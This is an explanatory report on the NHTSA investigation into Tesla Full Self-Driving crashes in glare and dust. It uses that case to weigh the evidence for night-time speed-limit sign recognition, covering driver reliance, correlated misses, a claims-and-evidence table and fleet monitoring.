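A US investigation shows what can happen when a system fails to detect that its cameras' view is degraded. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These conditions included glare and airborne particles such as dust. Tesla's records also include further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of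 a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know which cars had received it. Tesla has also said that a "direct photon counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare. Using the sensor's raw counts could avoid losses in image processing, but it cannot remove the random noise that stray light adds, so the claim needs test evidence.

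In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a formal demand for data as part of an engineering analysis, the next stage of the investigation. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is often the last stage before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The Chinese outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that Tesla had until 12 August to reply and that NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case.

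The crashes involved other road users and objects, so they are not evidence that the cars misread signs. Nine crashes also don't give a failure rate. NHTSA suspects under-reporting, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes. It also notes that headlights may provide enough light in ordinary darkness, so the case concerns glare, fog and dust more than unlit roads.

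The demand for data does suggest that, for sign recognition, a carmaker should set a time limit for alerting the driver as well as a detection rate. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise a condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long before it disengages. Suppose a driver can read a sign from 50 m away, but the car alerts the driver that its camera is blinded only when it is 15 m from the sign. At 50 km/h, the driver has about one second left to look for the sign.

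### Is the driver an adequate backup?

The European Commission justifies modest requirements by saying that the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit. This is reasonable for a car that only warns, since a driver who ignores the display is no worse off than in an older car. But a safety argument has to estimate how often the driver will catch the system's errors, and knowing who is responsible for them doesn't provide that estimate.

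Glare can hide a sign from the driver and the camera at the same moment. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 signs. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same sign about once. But suppose 10 of the signs have glare, and each misses 8 of those and 2 of the other 90. Both would then miss the same sign about six times, although each still misses only 10 overall. The map may help, except where the sign is new or temporary.

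Drivers may also look for signs less carefully if the display is usually right. They can easily notice its errors by day, but they are more likely to depend on it on a dark road, where the camera has most trouble. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system. A carmaker that follows the standard therefore cannot simply assume that the driver is attentive.

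The evidence on reliance comes mainly from cars that do more of the driving. NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine Tesla crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. A driver who steers and brakes all the time is probably more alert than one supervising Tesla's system, so it would be wrong to assume that drivers rely as heavily on a speed-limit display. But once the cruise control adopts the limit automatically, the driver is supervising too, and the carmaker should measure how many wrong limits drivers correct at night before relying on a figure such as nine in ten.

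### The claims and their evidence

The table sets out a safety argument for reading speed limits at night and rates the published evidence for each claim. Carmakers may have better unpublished evidence.

| Claim | Published evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker has defined the ODD | Manuals warn of glare, weak headlamps and worn signs but give no measured limits | Partial |
| Each lighting condition has its own requirement | The EU and Euro NCAP set no separate pass mark for night | None |
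| Training and test images cover the ODD | Real night benchmarks exist, but the main ones do not test a 50 against an 80 | Partial |
| The system meets its requirements at night | A supplier's own recordings show few missed signs, but hardly any tests compare production cars by day and night | Weak |
| The car detects images too poor to read | The Fraunhofer wrapper worked on artificially degraded signs, while Tesla's system missed real glare | Weak |
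| The car falls back safely | Some cars have a symbol for "no speed limit information", but EU rules do not require one for darkness | Partial |
| The carmaker monitors errors in use | The EU collects data on how often drivers switch ISA off, but not on misread signs | None |

A carmaker can fill in some of these rows without road tests, because defining the ODD and setting a requirement for each lighting condition depend more on judgment than on data. The rows on test results and poor images need real night drives, along with a list of the signs made by driving the same route in daylight.

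Monitoring could supply far more evidence than test drives can. If each of 10,000 cars passes 560 speed-limit changes a year in the dark, the fleet passes about 15,000 a night, five times the 3,000 required by the earlier calculation. The carmaker could compare each sign's night and daytime readings. If 50 cars read a sign as 50 by day and 12 of 40 read it as 80 at night, either the sheeting has worn or the software has a weakness, and a photograph would probably show which.

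The comparison would miss signs that the software misreads in the same way by day and by night, and temporary signs that few cars pass. It also works only if the cars record the light, the weather and the software version, and record what the camera read separately from what the map supplied.
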